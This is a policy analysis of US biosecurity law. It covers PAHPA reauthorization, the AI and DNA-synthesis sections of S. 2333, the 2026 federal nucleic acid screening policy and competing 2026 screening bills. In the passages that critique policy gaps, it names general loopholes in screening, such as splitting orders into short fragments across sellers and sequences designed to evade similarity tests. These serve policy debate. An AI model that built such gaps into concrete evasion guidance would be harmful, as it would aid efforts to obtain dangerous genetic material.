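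Executive Order 14239, also from March 2025, shifts responsibility for disaster planning from the federal government to state and local authorities. Murphy reports that states would have to assess and manage their own readiness, including supplies of protective equipment and countermeasures. The order also favours a "risk-informed" approach over the "all-hazards" approach that gave PAHPA its name. ASPR must still carry out its statutory duties, since an executive order cannot repeal them, but the administration can decide how much effort to put into each.

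Andy Pickett, who runs emergency preparedness for Pennsylvania's health department, said at the same panel that states needed time and clear expectations about what to stockpile. Pickett also pointed out that PHEMCE gives no vote to the people who use its products. This matters more if states are to hold their own supplies, because a state could have to buy countermeasures it had no part in choosing.

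Unlike the executive order, the administration's 2026 budget request, which proposed closing some ASPR programmes and moving others, needed Congress's agreement. ASPR still needs Congress for some of what it wants. In its September post, it asked for direct-hire powers for the disaster medical teams, whose present hiring power is temporary. O'Connell made much the same request three years earlier under a different president.

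These changes affect how many people at ASPR are available to assess a new threat and how quickly their warnings would reach the HHS Secretary.

### The Dunn–Trahan bill

In early 2026 Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, took over the renewal effort in the House, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-lead. They began by asking interested groups for advice. The American Hospital Association replied on 17 February with its *Comments on RFI for Reauthorization of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

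Reiling's coalition also replied, mostly about BARDA. It wanted dedicated funding for work on emerging infectious diseases, which BARDA and outside partners estimate would cost $775 million. Congress has mostly paid for this work through emergency laws after outbreaks such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. The coalition also asked Congress to explicitly authorize BARDA to invest in mRNA technology, and to require regular public reports on BARDA's investments, whoever leads HHS. These requests suggest that some supporters of renewal now want the law to protect ASPR's programmes from policy changes at HHS as well as expand them.

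Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill on 24 November 2026. In the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she stressed measles, flu and support for hospitals and local health departments. Dunn spoke of national security, citing outbreaks of new kinds of Ebola, a reported incident in Russia that may have involved plague, and Iran's nuclear programme. He also called for "clear coordination among our federal agencies" and accountability for spending, two of Paragon's concerns in 2023.

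The bill is bipartisan, unlike the House bills of 2023, but it has very little time to pass. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, 40 days after the bill's introduction, and any bill not enacted by then expires. The 2023 House bills took 19 days to go from introduction to committee approval, and went no further. Separate floor votes in both chambers before January therefore look unlikely.

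The more plausible route to renewal is the year-end package that Senate leaders were still negotiating on 3 December. A similar package failed in 2024, and negotiators could instead use this one to extend the expiring powers again and leave the renewal for later.

If the bill dies, its supporters will have to start again in the new Congress. Roll Call's *Health Care* page reported in November that Rand Paul had chosen to become ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, on the Senate health committee. Paul voted against S. 2333 in 2023 and would be the minority's lead negotiator on a new version. He could not defeat a bill alone, but like any senator he could block unanimous consent, the shortcut the Senate used to pass the 2013 renewal. Senate leaders would then have to use scarce floor time to pass the bill.

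## What the renewal drafts said about AI and DNA synthesis

Title IV of S. 2333, the Senate's 2023 renewal bill, was devoted to biosecurity. The version that the health committee sent to the full Senate that September would have ordered a study of AI threats, updated HHS's voluntary guidance for DNA sellers, and extended the select agent rules to more synthetic material. Only the select agent change would have put a legal duty on anyone outside government.

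Congress never passed the bill. The White House has since made screening a condition of research funding, and a 2026 Senate bill would let the Commerce Department require it of every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States.

### What Title IV would have required

| Section of S. 2333 | Who would have acted | Deadline after enactment | Binding outside government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401: wider select agent rules | HHS Secretary, who could grant exemptions | None | Yes |
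| 402: system for reporting laboratory accidents | HHS Secretary | 3 years | No, reports would be voluntary |
| 403: review of biosafety and biosecurity oversight | A federal science advisory board | Board to receive the task within 4 years | No |
| 405: gene synthesis | HHS Secretary | 1 year for new guidance, none for the other duties | No |
| 407: AI threats to health security | HHS Secretary and the National Academies | HHS to seek a contract within 45 days, study due 2 years after the contract, HHS report 1 year after the study | No |

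None of these sections names ASPR. The Secretary could have passed the work to it, as happened with the earlier screening guidance.

Section 407 would have had HHS commission the study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the government. The study would have had to consider the "current or prospective use or misuse" of AI, including open-source models and large language models. It would have covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and how AI might affect protection against them. The Academies would also have described which offices in HHS and other departments were responsible for spotting and reducing the risks, and where there were gaps. Senators probably did not think PAHPA already settled those questions, since they proposed a study to answer them.

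If Congress had enacted the bill on 30 September 2023 and HHS had signed the contract 45 days later, the study would not have been due until mid-November 2025. HHS would then have had until mid-November 2026 to tell Congress what it had done about the findings. Section 407 gave the Academies no right to test an unreleased model or see a developer's safety results, so the study would have depended on public information and whatever companies chose to share.

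Two separate bills also dealt with AI. S. 2346, from Senators Ted Budd and Edward Markey, would have given HHS 180 days to write a strategy on AI threats to public health, and it was reintroduced in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704) would have directed ASPR to assess the biological risks from AI and to run initiatives to counter them. This would have changed ASPR's position more than anything in Title IV, because ASPR is already allowed to consider AI when it assesses threats, but the bill would have required it to. Like section 407, both bills dealt with government study and planning, and neither would have let HHS give orders to an AI developer.

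Section 405 would have required HHS to update its 2010 guidance for DNA sellers within a year. HHS updated the guidance in 2023 without the bill, so the bill's continuing duties would have made more difference. HHS would have kept a list of sequences of concern and taken suggestions for it through a public docket. It would have surveyed the companies that make synthesis equipment, products and screening software to learn how many products existed and what they could do. It would have helped any seller or software developer that asked.

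The guidance would have covered customer checks, safeguards built into synthesis machines, and computer-readable order records. The Secretary would have set the minimum sequence length it covered. Like the existing guidance, it would have been voluntary.

Section 401 would have gone much further. The Senate HELP Committee described it as a clarification that the select agent rules cover "functionally equivalent variants or synthetic products" of listed agents. The text was broader than that. It would have added four kinds of material to the list:

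- any biological agent carrying genetic code for a virulence factor (a component that helps a pathogen cause disease) from a listed agent or toxin;
- any agent or toxin whose genes for virulence or toxicity closely resemble those of a listed one;
- any synthetically derived agent or toxin with the virulence or toxicity characteristics of a listed one;
- any DNA or RNA that encodes components contributing to a listed agent's ability to cause disease, spread or poison.

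The last item would have covered much more than DNA that can produce a whole virus. A company that sold a single gene from a listed pathogen, and the customer who bought it, might both have had to register with the select agent programme. A harmless laboratory bacterium with one such gene added would also have been covered, unless the Secretary exempted it. This could have included much ordinary vaccine research, and the bill set no deadline for deciding on exemptions.

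Section 401 does not mention AI, but it would have affected AI-designed agents more directly than section 407. If someone had used a design tool to make a toxin that worked like a listed one but had a very different sequence, the test of genetic resemblance would have missed it. The test of toxicity characteristics would have caught it, but only if somebody knew what the toxin did. That is hard to tell from an order form, so the rule would have been more useful for prosecuting someone who had made the toxin than for stopping the sale.

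It is unclear how much of this the House would have accepted. Any biosecurity provisions in the December 2024 renewal failed with it. A press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not list AI or DNA synthesis among the main aims of the Dunn–Trahan bill, but press releases cover only a bill's selling points, so the bill may still address them.

### The dispute over section 405

In IFP's *Using PAHPA to Address Biosecurity Threats* (2023), a letter to the committee leaders of both chambers, Arielle D'Souza argued that section 405 "may do more harm than good" because it would create a database of harmful sequences, which could spread dangerous genetic information, while leaving companies free to print and ship those sequences. D'Souza wanted Congress to adopt the screening requirements in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and apply them to the private sector as well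 as to federal agencies.

The objection is partly right. Section 405 required a public docket for suggestions and did not require HHS to keep the resulting list secret. Many pathogen genomes are already public, but a list of the parts that make them dangerous would save an attacker some work. But sellers cannot screen for sequences they do not know about, and a mandatory system would need a list too. Secrecy rules would have dealt with the information risk even if screening had stayed voluntary. The 2026 Senate bill takes this approach by keeping the docket but requiring that submissions protect privacy and that the system meet "strong data security and confidentiality standards."

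The case for a voluntary system rests largely on its history. After scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse, and they had developed screening software by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). HHS can also revise guidance faster than a formal regulation, which helps when the technology changes quickly.

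When screening is voluntary, a buyer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen, and companies that screen bear costs that their rivals avoid. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the 2026 Senate bill for setting standards that many leading US firms already follow. If so, a mandate would cost those firms little and would mostly affect the rest of the market.

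In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. The estimate supports the view that screening is cheap relative to the harm it might prevent. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because any such figure depends heavily on guesses about how often attacks would happen and how many of them screening would stop.

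Established companies may also benefit from rules that burden smaller competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the main policy challenges. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards would help prevent regulatory capture.

### Screening as a condition of federal funding

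The White House acted first on federal funding, when its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 under Biden's AI order. Under the framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and benchtop synthesis machines only from sellers that screened. The framework relied mainly on sellers to declare that they complied.

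On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. ASPR's web page for researchers, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that a new version would follow. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

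Under the new policy, a seller that wants federally funded customers must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Sellers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

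A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

HHS keeps part of the work. It and the Department of Agriculture will publish the list of approved sellers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, which provides research-compliance training. Once the policy is fully in force, it will also supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance that HHS issued through ASPR, even if Congress does nothing.

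*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, contains reactions from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but noted that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different sellers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.

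A larger gap is that the policy applies only to people and institutions that receive federal research money. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a company that doesn't screen, and a company with no federally funded customers has little reason to start screening. A later president could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

### The 2026 bills

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would close much of the funding gap by giving the Commerce Secretary a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis equipment to customers in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Sellers would have to check customers and screen orders against a list of sequences that Commerce would maintain. They would also share information about suspicious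 orders through a system that could detect a buyer who had split a dangerous sequence among several companies. This would address part of Esvelt's objection, although its effectiveness would depend on how short a fragment the rules covered.

Commerce would audit sellers and test them with disguised dangerous orders at random intervals. A seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, the Attorney General could sue, and a court could order damages of up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from a company. The bill would also replace all voluntary federal guidance on screening, including what remained of ASPR's guidance. It would not change the select agent list, so it has no equivalent of section 401.

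Two DNA makers that the bill would regulate, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, endorse it, according to Sen. Cotton. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in this solution because it places the legal duty on DNA sellers and doesn't restrict their models. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since an attacker with good advice from a chatbot would still need the physical material.

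The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), a narrower House bill from Representatives Andrea Salinas and Rich McCormick, would support screening through federal research law. It directs NIST to develop technical standards for accuracy and operational security, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner op-ed that surveys the competing bills. Better standards would help sellers who already screen but would not, on their own, require other sellers to start.

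Another House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). That committee also handles PAHPA, and Trahan sits on its health subcommittee, so members could attach screening rules to a future renewal. This would add to an already large bill. The two NTI specialists would rather have Congress merge H.R. 10197 with S. 3741 and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. They also want it to cover sales to foreign customers.

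### HHS or Commerce

Responsibility for screening is moving from HHS towards the Commerce Department, though HHS keeps some of it. In 2023, for example, Section 405 would have made HHS responsible for the list of sequences of concern. The November 2026 policy gives that job to NIST, and S. 3741 would give it to the Commerce Secretary.

There are good reasons for the move. NIST specialises in tests and standards, and screening programs need to be tested for how often they miss dangerous sequences or block harmless ones. Commerce also deals with companies that have no connection to federal health research, and it already runs export controls, including some that apply to genetic material. Section 405 itself directed HHS to take those controls into account.

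HHS is better placed to judge which sequences are dangerous because it employs the people who study what they do in a living body. If Commerce regulated DNA orders while the CDC regulated select agents, one shipment could fall under two departments with different lists. Commerce might also be too lenient with an industry it wants to see grow. S. 3741 directs it to avoid unnecessary burdens on innovation, which is sensible but gives sellers an argument against strict rules.

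Commerce and HHS could divide the work, with Commerce responsible for the sellers and HHS for judging which sequences are dangerous. S. 3741 allows this, since the Secretary must consult other agencies about the list, but it doesn't name HHS. The bill treats screening as a stopgap while the government works out a broader plan. OSTP would have 90 days to review all federal biosecurity and biosafety powers and draw up a plan to improve them. It would then advise Congress on which powers to consolidate and whether a new body should hold them.

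### Whether a study and a strategy still fit

The review that S. 3741 assigns to OSTP overlaps with the study in section 407, since both are meant to find gaps in federal responsibility. The OSTP review would take months instead of years, which better suits how quickly new AI models are released.

Discussion of AI-related biological risk has also become more specific. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose AI models, specialised biological AI tools and biological data as separate governance problems. A White House policy on high-risk life sciences research calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov (*White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The open letter from the AI companies shows that their leaders take the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence of how much a model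 would help an attacker. HHS would still benefit from a strategy that assigned each of these problems to an office, with ASPR an obvious candidate for countermeasures, but a strategy could not require DNA sellers to refuse orders.
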